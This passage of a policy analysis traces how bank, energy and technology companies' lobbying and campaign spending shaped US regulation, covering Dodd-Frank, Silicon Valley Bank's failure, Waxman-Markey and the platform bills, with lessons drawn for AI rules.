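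Donors usually give more to the majority party, and Republicans had won back the House in 2010, which seems to explain part of this shift. But donors who wanted only access would not have abandoned a sitting president with a good chance of re-election. Many were probably reacting to the new rules and spending to replace the people who wrote them.

### What the money went along with

In 2008 the House voted on two rescue bills. One offered federal insurance to help struggling homeowners replace their mortgages, and the other let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion, mainly to rescue financial firms. *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2010) compared members' votes with the mortgage defaults in their districts, their contributions from the financial industry and their ideology. Members whose constituents had defaulted on their mortgages more often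 were more likely to support the homeowners' bill, especially in competitive districts. In a 2009 draft, Mian and colleagues reported that defaults on other kinds of debt had no such effect, which suggests that members were responding to the problem the bill addressed.

Members of Congress who received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the bank rescue. Conservatives responded less to both voters and donors, which gives donors a reason to focus on moderates in each party. The contributions may not have changed votes, because banks may have given more to members who already agreed with them. Money alone also can't explain why the House rejected the rescue by 228 to 205 on September 29 and passed an amended version by 263 to 171 four days later, since contributions had hardly changed. By then, the stock market had fallen sharply and the Senate had added tax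 breaks.

Lobbying was also associated with riskier lending. Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, matched lenders' lobbying on mortgage issues with their loans from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied more made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, and both their lending and the share of loans they sold to investors grew faster. In 2008, borrowers fell behind on payments more often in areas where these lenders had expanded fastest. Lobbying lenders were also more likely to be bailed out. Their shares did unusually badly when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and unusually well when the government announced the bailout.

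These results do not establish that lobbying caused the risk-taking. A lender that plans to grow fast has more reason both to lobby and to loosen its standards, and an overconfident lender might oppose new rules in good faith. The stock market's reaction shows that investors expected these firms to gain from the rescue, but the reason could have been the firms' bad loans rather than their political connections.

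The study closest to the definition of capture is *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019), which covered all US commercial and savings banks. It found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied. If regulators acted against 20 of every 1,000 banks that did not lobby, they would act against about 11 of every 1,000 similar banks that did.

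Better-run banks might both lobby more and break fewer rules, so Lambert used instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that affects whether a bank lobbies but has no other connection with enforcement, and it uses only the differences in lobbying that the factor explains. However, no test can fully prove that the factor has no other connection with enforcement.

Lambert also found that lobbying banks were riskier and less profitable than their peers, which counts against the explanation that lobbying gives regulators accurate information about sound banks. The Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a summary of the paper, says the results fit regulatory capture better, but that information may still explain some of the lobbying. Besides taking formal enforcement actions, examiners send banks many confidential warnings, so a bank with no public action against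 it may still have received plenty of criticism.

### The Dodd-Frank Act and the fight over its details

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. It put bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. These companies had to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession, and plan for their own orderly failure. The law also required regulators to set tougher standards for capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and for liquidity, a bank's supply of assets it can quickly turn into cash.

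Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the final bill, but its sponsors needed the three in the Senate to reach 60 votes. One of them, Scott Brown of Massachusetts, used that position to get negotiators to drop a $19 billion levy on large financial firms and soften the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. The industry benefited from having an ally in the Senate even though the bill became law.

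Much of the law depended on rules that agencies still had to write. Regulators did not finish the Volcker rule until December 2013, after receiving more than 18,000 comments. Banks could return to a technical question for years after most voters had lost interest in it.

Congress made its first notable cut to Dodd-Frank in December 2014. The law had required banks to move some trading in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, out of the units whose deposits the government insures. Congress repealed most of that requirement in a large spending bill that neither party wanted to see fail. The House had already passed the repeal as a separate bill in 2013, with the votes of 70 Democrats, and The New York Times found that recommendations from Citigroup accounted for more than 70 of that bill's 85 lines. Having supporters in both parties helped the repeal pass under a Democratic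 president as a small part of a larger bill.

### The 2018 law and the case for it

Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2017 and tried to undo much of Dodd-Frank. Their Financial CHOICE Act passed the House 233 to 186 on party lines, but the Senate never voted on it because no Democrats there would help it reach 60 votes.

A narrower bill, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, became law in May 2018. It raised the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Senate passed it by 67 to 31, with 17 votes from the Democratic caucus, and the House by 258 to 159, with 33 Democrats in favour.

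There were serious public arguments for the bill. A compliance officer costs a small bank about as much as a large one, so a new $100,000 salary takes a tenth of the profit of a bank earning $1 million but only 0.01% of the profit of a bank earning $1 billion. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis estimated in 2013 that hiring two more employees would make about a third of banks with under $50 million in assets unprofitable. Even Barney Frank, one of the two legislators Dodd-Frank is named after, called the $50 billion threshold a mistake and proposed raising it to between $100 billion and $125 billion.

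Those arguments justified some parts of the law better than others. Exempting banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule helped small banks. Raising the supervision threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion helped large regional banks but not community banks, which were all far below the old threshold. The Congressional Budget Office judged that the bill would slightly raise the chance of a large bank failing.

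It is unclear how much the banks' money influenced the 17 Democratic votes. Several of those senators, including Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota and Joe Donnelly of Indiana, were running for re-election that year in states Trump had won. They were also among the Senate's leading recipients of bank contributions. They had political reasons to support a popular bill for local banks even without the money, and banks had reason to give to them because they were moderates in close races.

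The law loosened regulation of regional banks but let the Federal Reserve (the Fed) keep stricter standards for any bank with more than $100 billion in assets. In 2019 the Fed instead wrote rules that reduced requirements for most of these banks. KQED's account of the Fed's later review also describes a cultural shift toward less assertive policing of banks.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

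Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. In 2015, when it had a little under $50 billion in assets, its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the threshold. Congress did so, and SVB was among the banks that benefited. Its assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Becker also sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB.

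In March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and said it needed more capital. Ninety-four per cent of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, its head of bank supervision. The review blamed SVB's managers and directors for failing to manage the bank's risks, and Fed supervisors for underestimating the problems and doing too little about those they found. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks had. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* quotes the fourth finding, Barr's view that a shift in supervisory policy had weakened supervision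 by, among other things, reducing standards.

The review concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented SVB's failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Fed staff estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Those shortfalls would have been an early warning, although SVB's examiners had already given others that nobody acted on. The stress tests might have helped less, because the Fed's scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would fall.

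The Federal Reserve warned that the review had taken only about six weeks and had the benefit of hindsight. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the review should have blamed inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases, not the 2018 reform. Higher rates did cause the losses on SVB's bonds, but all banks faced the same rates, and most had prepared better.

Two other large banks, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months of SVB, but only SVB is a good test of the 2018 law. All three had between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets, the range the law affected. Signature and First Republic had no holding companies, however, so most of the Fed's stricter standards would not have covered them even under the old threshold.

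### A second review with a different answer

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Fed's head of supervision, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling. According to its first findings, described in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but a culture of risk aversion made doing nothing feel safer. Bowman said that the 2018 law did not cause the delays. The review also cleared Randal Quarles, who ran Fed supervision when it wrote the 2019 rules, partly because he had stepped down in October 2021.

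That last argument is weak, because the 2019 rules stayed in force after Quarles left and still determined how much liquidity SVB had to hold. Starling's two interim reports are also hard to reconcile. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that the first said supervisors had failed to act, while the second said they had taken substantial action that did not resolve the problems. The Fed has not released the full first report, so outsiders cannot check how Starling reached either conclusion.

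Both reviews came from officials with a stake in the answer. Barr wanted stronger rules and was examining policies that a predecessor had introduced. Bowman had voted for those policies, as Democratic senators pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The senators also identified Starling, the firm that cleared Quarles, as the publisher of a recent report called *Supervisors on Supervision*. Winokur (2026), in *Not Only a Corporate Matter*, notes that Quarles co-wrote the report's opening letter. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, criticised Barr's review too, telling American Banker (*Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*) that it had left out important facts that might embarrass the Fed.

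The two accounts are compatible. Timid supervisors explain why the Fed ignored warnings, and looser rules explain why SVB had a thinner cushion when the warnings came true. Blaming only the supervisors supports reorganising them, while also blaming the 2018 law would support reversing it.

### Where bank rules stand in late 2026

After SVB failed, regulators tried to tighten the rules. In July 2023 they proposed raising capital requirements by about 19% for the largest banks, under an international agreement called Basel III. The proposal would also have restored most of the stricter treatment for banks above $100 billion. Bowman, then a Fed governor, objected that it would flatten the regulatory differences between large banks of different sizes, according to Banking Exchange's *Fed's Bowman recommits to regulating banks by size*. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and in 2024 Barr offered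 to cut the increase to about 9%. In March 2026 regulators withdrew the 2023 plan, which had never taken effect, and proposed a new one, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

Bowman defends the new approach as better matched to risk. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026) argued that it removes overlapping requirements while still closing gaps. By December 1, the Fed expected to finish it shortly. Several other changes have already gone through or are on the way:

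- The Fed has relaxed a rule that made the largest banks hold capital against all their assets, however safe, and banks are using the room to buy more government bonds, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*.
- In September the Fed voted 6–1 to let banks comment on its stress-test models and scenarios each year and to average the results over two years, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports.
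- The Fed plans to adjust its own size thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth, so that a bank will have to be larger before tougher standards apply. Banks had hoped for a link to growth, according to Bautzer (2026), in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*.
- Bowman has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%.

The staff cut may matter as much as any of the rule changes, because a rule restrains a bank only if someone checks that the bank follows it. The remaining examiners may also be under pressure. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* cites reports that Bowman may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained. These allegations come from political opponents, who ask about them in the letter but don't prove them.

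Members of both parties in Congress are still willing to loosen bank rules. In July 2026 the House passed a bank deregulation package with bipartisan support, though the package still needed 60 votes in the Senate (Williams 2026, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*).

### Early repeal or quiet loosening

| Year | Change | Who made it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Congress, with three Republican votes in each chamber | Stricter |
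| 2014 | Repeal of most of the derivatives requirement | Congress, inside a spending bill | Looser |
| 2017 | Financial CHOICE Act | House Republicans alone | None, because it died in the Senate |
| 2018 | Threshold raised to $250 billion | Congress, with votes from both parties | Looser |
| 2019 | Lighter rules for most regional banks | The Fed | Looser |
| 2023 | Proposal for more capital | The Fed and two other regulators | None, because regulators withdrew it |
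| 2026 | Lighter stress tests and leverage rule | Mainly the Fed | Looser |

The bank case suggests that rules are loosened quietly, years after they pass. Congress never repealed Dodd-Frank and took nearly eight years to make a major cut to it. The only attempt at full repeal was also the most partisan. Banks' allies in both parties helped them get narrower changes, which some Democrats could defend to voters as relief for local lenders. Dodd-Frank now requires much less of a bank with $200 billion in assets, a change that a forecaster who looked only for repeal would miss.

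Agencies made many of the changes without needing 60 votes in the Senate. Those changes depended on who won the presidency, because the president appoints the regulators. An industry with allies in both parties can get modest bills through Congress under either, but it gets the most from agencies when its allies hold the White House. Forecasters should therefore predict changes to a law's text and to its enforcement separately, and expect enforcement to change faster.

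A crisis may not restore lost rules. The 2008 crisis led to Dodd-Frank, but the far smaller crisis of 2023 led to a proposal that regulators later withdrew. The opportunity for reform was brief, and the government had protected depositors so quickly that few voters suffered.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if banks had spent less. Part of the 2018 law might have passed on its merits, and a Republican president would probably have appointed more lenient regulators anyway. The case also differs from AI because the consumer groups and unions that defended Dodd-Frank never had nearly as much money as the banks. Public First spent more on the 2026 elections than many industries do, so politicians who defend AI rules may have more protection than those who defended bank rules after 2010.

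## What followed from energy companies' political spending

Banks mostly fought the rules Congress wrote for them, or asked for exemptions. Some of the largest energy companies instead asked Congress to limit their pollution, while trade associations they belonged to campaigned against the bill that followed. This looks like hedging across policies, but researchers still disagree about whether the companies' public statements were sincere.

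### The companies that asked for a limit on carbon

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) formed in January 2007 to press for a national law cutting greenhouse gas emissions. By early 2009 its members were 26 corporations and five environmental groups, according to Petroleum Economist's *US* (2009). The corporations included the oil companies BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell, and the electricity companies Duke Energy, Exelon and PG&E.

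USCAP wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government sets a yearly limit on emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lowers that limit over time. Each company must hand in a permit for every ton it emits, and it can buy permits from companies that have cut more than they needed to. Who gets the permits, and at what price, greatly affects companies' costs. A power company that emits 10 million tons a year would pay $150 million if it had to buy permits at $15 each. If the government gave it all the permits, it would pay nothing and could sell any it didn't use.

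USCAP's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009) proposed cutting emissions to between 80% and 86% of their 2005 level by 2020. According to a footnote, each member would argue for its own preferred target within that range. Members also made their support for the targets conditional on a generous supply of offsets, which are credits for emissions cuts outside the capped industries, such as in forests abroad.

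On June 26, 2009, the House voted 219 to 212 to pass the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which was modelled on the blueprint and is usually called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors. The bill would have limited emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, with free permits for oil refiners, some coal-fired power plants and industries that compete with imports (Holt and Whitney, 2009, *Greenhouse Gas Legislation*). It would also have suspended state cap-and-trade programmes from 2012 to 2017 and limited how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could use some of its existing powers.

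The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main association, fought the bill and organised rallies against it in the summer of 2009. All three oil companies in USCAP were members of the institute. Greenpeace called on Shell and BP to leave the institute, but in February 2010 BP and ConocoPhillips left USCAP (Inside Climate News, *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership*, 2010). Shell stayed in both groups.

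Each company gave a reason for leaving the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). ConocoPhillips (2010) said the House and Senate proposals penalised American refineries and ignored what natural gas could do to cut emissions. A BP spokesman told Roll Call, in *Three Commercial Giants Depart U.S. Climate Action Partnership* (2010), that the company could argue for a good bill more effectively on its own. Refiners had some reason to complain about their share of permits. They would have received 2% of the total, enough to cover only about half the emissions from refining, according to Power Magazine's *Three Firms Quit USCAP*. They would also have had to hold permits for the carbon in the fuel they sold. USCAP's own blueprint had put that duty on fuel suppliers, though it called this an accounting function and wanted drivers to see the cost in the price of fuel.

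Four weeks before the two companies left, Republicans had won a Senate seat in Massachusetts and ended the Democrats' 60-vote majority. Senate leaders gave up on the bill that summer without holding a vote.

### Whether the support was sincere

*Polluting industries as climate protagonists* (Grumbach 2015) argues that the industry mainly worked to keep things as they were, and that companies also joined USCAP, the cap-and-trade coalition, because a law might pass anyway and members could shape it.

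In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) judge why a company supports a policy by asking whether the policy would have helped its profits and whether the company took the same position everywhere. They call support sincere when the policy suits the company, and strategic when the company would rather have no policy but expects a worse one otherwise.

Exelon generated over 90% of its power from nuclear plants, which emit no carbon, and expected a net gain from climate rules equal to 36% of its operating income. PG&E, which owned no coal plants, expected a gain of 8%. Exelon and PG&E both left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate rules. Duke generated nearly 70% of its power from coal, so it stood to lose from those rules unless it received many free permits. Its chief executive, Jim Rogers, said in 2005 that when a parade forms in Washington, you can let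 it walk over you or "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours".

Companies like Duke had good reason to expect climate regulation. Both candidates for president in 2008 promised climate legislation, California and groups of other states were building their own carbon markets, and the EPA said it would regulate greenhouse gases if Congress did not. A national market with free permits looked cheap compared with state markets and EPA rules.

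A costly rule can even raise a company's profits if it costs a rival much more. In the standard economic model of two companies selling the same product,

profit = (top price − 2 × own unit cost + rival's unit cost)² / 9,

where the top price is the price at which customers stop buying and each extra unit on sale lowers the market price by $1. A rule that adds $1 to one company's unit cost and $3 to its rival's raises the first company's profit, because it loses 2 inside the brackets and gains 3. The rival has to bear more than twice the extra cost for this to happen. Electricity markets are far more complicated than this, but the sum explains how a company with nuclear plants could want a carbon price that a company with coal plants feared.

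The oil companies are harder to classify. Cambridge University Press' *A Snowball's Chance in Hell?* responds to Grumbach by noting that natural gas emits less carbon than coal when power plants burn it. A carbon price would have helped oil companies with large gas businesses take customers from coal, so their support may have reflected real interests. ConocoPhillips was one of the country's largest gas producers, and when it left USCAP it asked for more use of gas. But it was also a large refiner. It probably had a sincere interest in a carbon price that fell heavily on coal and lightly on petrol, but not in the bill that the House passed.

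The departures fit Grumbach's account better than the gas argument, though not perfectly. Strategic support should fade once the threat of a law fades, and BP and ConocoPhillips left soon after the bill lost its path through the Senate. But in November 2009, while Democrats still had 60 votes, oil companies were already trying inside USCAP to change the treatment of transport fuels, so their objections were not simply an excuse they found after the election.

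ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009 and kept that position while it opposed Waxman-Markey. Outsiders grew more suspicious after Greenpeace secretly recorded one of the company's senior lobbyists in 2021 saying that such a tax would never pass and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position. A company gives up nothing by supporting a policy that has no chance of passing, so such support reveals very little about what the company wants.

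### How far lobbying lowered the bill's chances

Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on Waxman-Markey, about 14% of all federal lobbying in 2009 and 2010. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices, rather than public statements, to work out which companies stood to gain or lose, a method Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy*. Prices in a betting market on whether the United States would adopt cap-and-trade gave a running estimate of the odds. If a company's shares tended to fall when the odds rose, investors expected the law to hurt it. For example, if the odds rose by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fell 0.5% more than the market, certain passage would cost the company about 5% of its value.

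Companies with more at stake also lobbied more, according to Rode. Meng and Rode used these figures to model lobbying as a contest in which each side spends money to change the odds. They concluded that companies expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying by both sides together cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Meng values those 13 points at $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that the whole bill would have prevented about $460 billion in damage.

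The 13-point estimate depends on the model because nobody could observe the bill's chances without lobbying. In that model, the bill had a 45% chance of failing even with no lobbying. Meng also lists other commonly cited causes of its defeat, including Senator Ted Kennedy's death, President Obama's decision to put health care first and the rise of the conservative Tea Party movement.

### Why a tiny effect can still pay

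Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied every energy proposal in the 2007–2008 Congress. Kang split bills into their separate provisions and followed each one as it moved between bills, which produced 538 policies. A solar tax credit, for example, first appeared in an energy bill that failed and later became law as part of the 2008 bank rescue. Of the 538 policies, 45 became law. Nearly three-quarters never got out of committee, so a study of floor votes would have missed them.

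Kang grouped the largest energy companies and associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. In Kang's model, each coalition decides whether to lobby on a policy and how much to spend, knowing that the others are doing the same. Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points on average, partly because coalitions on opposite sides cancelled out about 20% of each other's effect.

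Lobbying still returned between 137% and 152% on average, because the policies were worth so much. The coal coalition valued the average policy at about $800 million and spent roughly $290,000 on each policy it lobbied on. Raising the odds of such a policy by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $800,000, more than twice what the coalition spent.

Spending against a policy seemed to have more effect than spending for one. If only one coalition lobbied, $3 million could raise the chance of a policy it supported by at most 0.05 percentage points, but could lower the chance of a policy it opposed by up to 1.2 points. This difference is uncertain because the margin of error on the second figure includes zero, and the difference may disappear if the model uses a different equation. But it is consistent with Meng and Rode's findings and with how Congress works, since opponents need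 to stop a bill only once.

Kang also tracked 493 policies that did not pass in 2007–2008, and only two had become law by the end of 2012. Both concerned oil spills, and Congress passed them after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

The study leaves out proposals that legislators never wrote down. Kang warns that the industry's mere presence in Washington may keep some ideas off the agenda, so the small estimates do not mean that banning lobbying would have little effect.

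### Whether oil money follows votes

In *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues compared 28 years of campaign contributions with scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an advocacy group that rates members of Congress on their environmental votes. They wanted to find out whether contributions came before or after changes in voting.

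A 10% drop in a member's score brought roughly $1,700 more from oil and gas companies at the next election, according to *Study*, a news summary of the paper (Yirka, 2020). Gifts had no discernible effect on scores in the following term. The companies appear to have been helping friendly members stay in office, which fits support for a policy position much better than hedging across parties. The industry's giving also became more partisan, with the Republican share rising from 63% in 1990 to 88% in 2018, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Finds Statistical Correlation Between Voting Records & Campaign Cash* (2020).

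A reward can still influence people who expect it. If members know that votes against environmental rules bring in money later, some may cast those votes partly to get the money, and a study of changes after each gift would not detect that influence.

### Whether the three answers agree

Meng and Rode's 13 points are about 260 times Kang's average of 0.05, but the two studies measured very different amounts of lobbying. Kang's four coalitions spent an average of less than half a million dollars on each policy they lobbied on, against $700 million for Waxman-Markey. For a single opponent, Kang's estimates imply that

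chance after lobbying = chance before / (1 + 0.000163 × dollars spent^0.2885).

If one opponent spent $700 million, a bill with a 55% chance of passing would fall to about 52%. If four opponents split that sum equally, it would fall to about 48%, because in this model each group's first dollars have the largest effect. That drop is still smaller than the one to 42%, but no longer hundreds of times smaller. The calculation assumes far more spending than any in Kang's data and treats all $700 million as opposition, when some of it supported the bill. It can therefore show only that the gap between the studies is mostly a difference in scale.

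Goldberg and colleagues' result is consistent with both studies because it covers only how members voted after receiving gifts, and lobbying can succeed by preventing a vote. Waxman-Markey never reached a vote in the Senate, so its defeat did not affect any senator's environmental score.

### The clean-energy credits of 2022

After cap-and-trade failed, Democrats tried paying companies to cut emissions. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 offered tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars, batteries, nuclear plants, hydrogen and underground storage of captured carbon dioxide. Supporters expected the credits to last because companies would build factories and hire workers in Republican areas. By several counts, roughly four-fifths of the announced investment went to districts with Republican representatives.

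A rule or subsidy can give companies a reason to defend it. In Colorado, for example, utilities opposed a renewable-power requirement that voters approved in 2004. But Xcel Energy, the largest, found that the requirement cost its competitors more, and in 2007 it backed a stricter one.

The 2022 energy credits gained Republican defenders. Eighteen House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson in August 2024 not to repeal them all, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025. Yet none of the 21 voted against the budget bill that cut the credits. It passed the House in May 2025 by 215 to 214, so a single defection would have stopped it. Four Republican senators also wrote in defence of the credits, and three of them voted for the final law, which Donald Trump signed on July 4. The law cut energy credits by roughly $500 billion over ten years.

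| Credit | What the 2025 law did | Notable defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended it after September 2025 | Carmakers |
| Home solar panels | Ended it after 2025 | Solar installers |
| Large wind and solar projects | Required them to start building by July 4, 2026, or to be running by the end of 2027 | Wind and solar developers, a few Republican senators |
| Hydrogen | Ended it for projects that start after 2027, two years later than the House wanted | Oil and gas companies |
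| Nuclear, geothermal and batteries | Kept it in full for projects that start by 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement | Power companies, the nuclear industry |
| Carbon capture | Kept it, and raised it for carbon used to extract oil | Oil companies |
| Low-carbon fuels | Extended it by two years, to 2029 | Farm groups, ethanol makers |

The credits that survived best had defenders with long-standing ties to Republicans. The American Petroleum Institute, which had fought Waxman-Markey, lobbied to keep the credits for carbon capture and hydrogen. ExxonMobil and Occidental, two oil companies with carbon-capture businesses, had argued for keeping parts of the 2022 law soon after Trump won. Solar and wind companies had many more projects in Republican districts, but the president disliked wind power and the party needed savings to pay for tax cuts. Credits for wind, solar and electric cars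 were among the most expensive, so cutting them saved the most. Both the source of a credit's support and its cost mattered, but we can't tell from one law which mattered more.

Elon Musk's position on the electric-car credit follows the same logic as the two-company calculation above. He said in 2024 that ending the subsidies would hurt Tesla slightly and devastate its competitors.

How Congress passed the 2022 law also affected how long it lasted. Democrats used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and no Republican voted for the law. Republicans could therefore undo it with the same procedure, and its clean-energy credits lost much of their value in less than three years. Dodd-Frank's opponents needed 60 Senate votes to change most of that law, which is one reason its first major cut took nearly eight years.

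The administration then narrowed the remaining tax credits. In August 2025 the Treasury decided that spending 5% of the cost would no longer count as starting a large wind or solar project. Republican senators Chuck Grassley and John Curtis had delayed Treasury nominees to press for rules that followed the law. In the bank case, too, agencies went further than Congress, loosening rules more than it had.

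### What to check when a company asks for rules

Outsiders can test an oil company's or AI developer's public support for regulation against other records, but lobbying reports alone are not enough. In 2008, PG&E spent over $27 million on lobbying while supporting climate legislation, and ExxonMobil spent $27.4 million while opposing it. Their similar totals don't show that they took opposite positions. Outsiders also need the company's letters on specific amendments, its positions in states that publish them, and an estimate of what the rule would cost it compared with its rivals.

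The details of a bill can reveal more about a company's interests than its general support for the bill does. For Waxman-Markey, these details included who received free permits, how many offsets a company could use, and which state and EPA rules the bill would displace. A company could sincerely want the bill and still gain mainly from its removal of existing rules. The conditions under which a company would withdraw its support also matter. USCAP's members had announced in advance that they would argue for different targets, and the oil companies withdrew their support over the bill's treatment of refineries.

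Strategic support can still help a law pass. The coalition's blueprint gave Waxman-Markey its structure, and the bill got further than any earlier national climate bill. Free permits also won over companies that would otherwise have fought it. emLab, Meng's research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues that choosing more carefully which companies get free permits could improve a future bill's chances. But such support lasts only while companies fear something worse, so a legislator who counts on it may lose it just when the bill gets into trouble.

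Trade associations' positions need the most careful interpretation, because a company may stay in an association it disagrees with to argue for change from inside. Inside Climate News' *Washington's Biggest Clean Energy Lobbying Group Pushes Natural Gas-Friendly Policy* describes the American Clean Power Association taking a position on the hydrogen credit that its wind-power members opposed. An association can also change its public position without changing what it lobbies for. After several associations that had fought Waxman-Markey endorsed carbon pricing, WRI, an environmental research organisation, warned that endorsements without action could be a way to delay climate policy.

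Membership in a lobbying group is better evidence of a company's position when the company has to choose between groups that disagree. Exelon and PG&E left the Chamber of Commerce, a powerful business lobby, over its opposition to climate legislation. BP and ConocoPhillips left USCAP, a coalition that supported climate legislation, and kept paying dues to the American Petroleum Institute, which was fighting the bill.

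## What followed from technology and cryptocurrency companies' spending

Two industries closer to AI than banking or energy have also spent heavily on both parties. The large internet platforms mostly wanted Congress to leave them alone, and it mostly did. Cryptocurrency companies wanted new laws, and they got one in July 2025 but failed to get a second in September 2026.

### How the platforms worked with both parties

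Facebook, now Meta, spent about $200,000 on federal lobbying in 2009 and about $20 million in 2021. Its senior executives had contacts in both parties. Joel Kaplan, who ran the Washington office, had worked for George W. Bush, and Sheryl Sandberg, the second-ranking executive, had been chief of staff at Bill Clinton's Treasury. Google, Amazon and Microsoft ran corporate PACs that split their donations evenly between the parties, as is typical of companies seeking access.

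Facebook also paid for campaigns under other names. It funded the American Edge Project, a nonprofit whose advertisements from 2020 on warned that new rules for American technology companies would help China. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that Facebook was paying Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to spread criticism of TikTok. Zac Moffatt, who heads the firm, now helps run Leading the Future, which makes a similar argument about China.

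### Why bills with sponsors from both parties stalled

Five major bills on the platforms had support from both parties between 2022 and 2024. None became law in the Congress that considered it.

| Bill | Main effect | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Stop the largest platforms favouring their own products | Senate committee approved it 16–6 in January 2022 |
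| Open App Markets Act | Let people install phone apps from outside Apple's and Google's stores | Senate committee approved it 20–2 in February 2022 |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Limit the personal data companies collect, and override most state privacy laws | House committee approved it 53–2 in July 2022 |
| American Privacy Rights Act | Second attempt at a general privacy law | House committee cancelled its vote in June 2024 |
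| Kids Online Safety Act | Make platforms take reasonable care to protect children | Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024 |

The privacy bills failed over two questions. Republicans generally wanted a federal law to override state laws, and Democrats generally wanted people to be able to sue companies that broke it. The 2022 bill gave each side part of what it wanted. But Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it would weaken her state's protections, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, thought its enforcement was too weak. Cantwell then helped write the 2024 version, which House Republican leaders opposed.

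The companies openly fought the antitrust bills. Bloomberg reported in September 2022 that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since the start of 2021. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer never scheduled a vote. He said the main bill lacked 60 supporters, which its sponsors disputed. Some Democrats also feared that it would stop platforms from removing hate speech. Existing disagreement and a crowded calendar were enough to stall the bills, so the companies did not have to change many minds. Kang's energy study also suggested that a bill's opponents have this advantage.

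Some opponents of the children's bill took no money from the platforms. Civil liberties and gay rights groups feared that officials would use it to remove lawful material, and some conservatives feared the same for their own speech. Among technology companies, Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the bill, while a trade association representing Meta and Google opposed it. House leaders never held a vote on it.

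The United States still had no general federal privacy law in mid-2026, and Congress had not successfully revived the antitrust bills. Legislation on children's online safety had moved further. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC in July that many Democrats had recently backed one such bill, which set a minimum federal privacy standard and let states add to it. Those Democrats therefore did not have to choose between a federal law and their own state's.

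Congress did pass some bills regulating platforms. In 2018 it made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking, after Facebook and the industry's main association dropped their opposition. Meta and other large platforms supported the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. The clearest example of a law passed against a platform's wishes was the 2024 act requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business or face a ban, but Donald Trump postponed enforcement for a year until a deal closed in January 2026.

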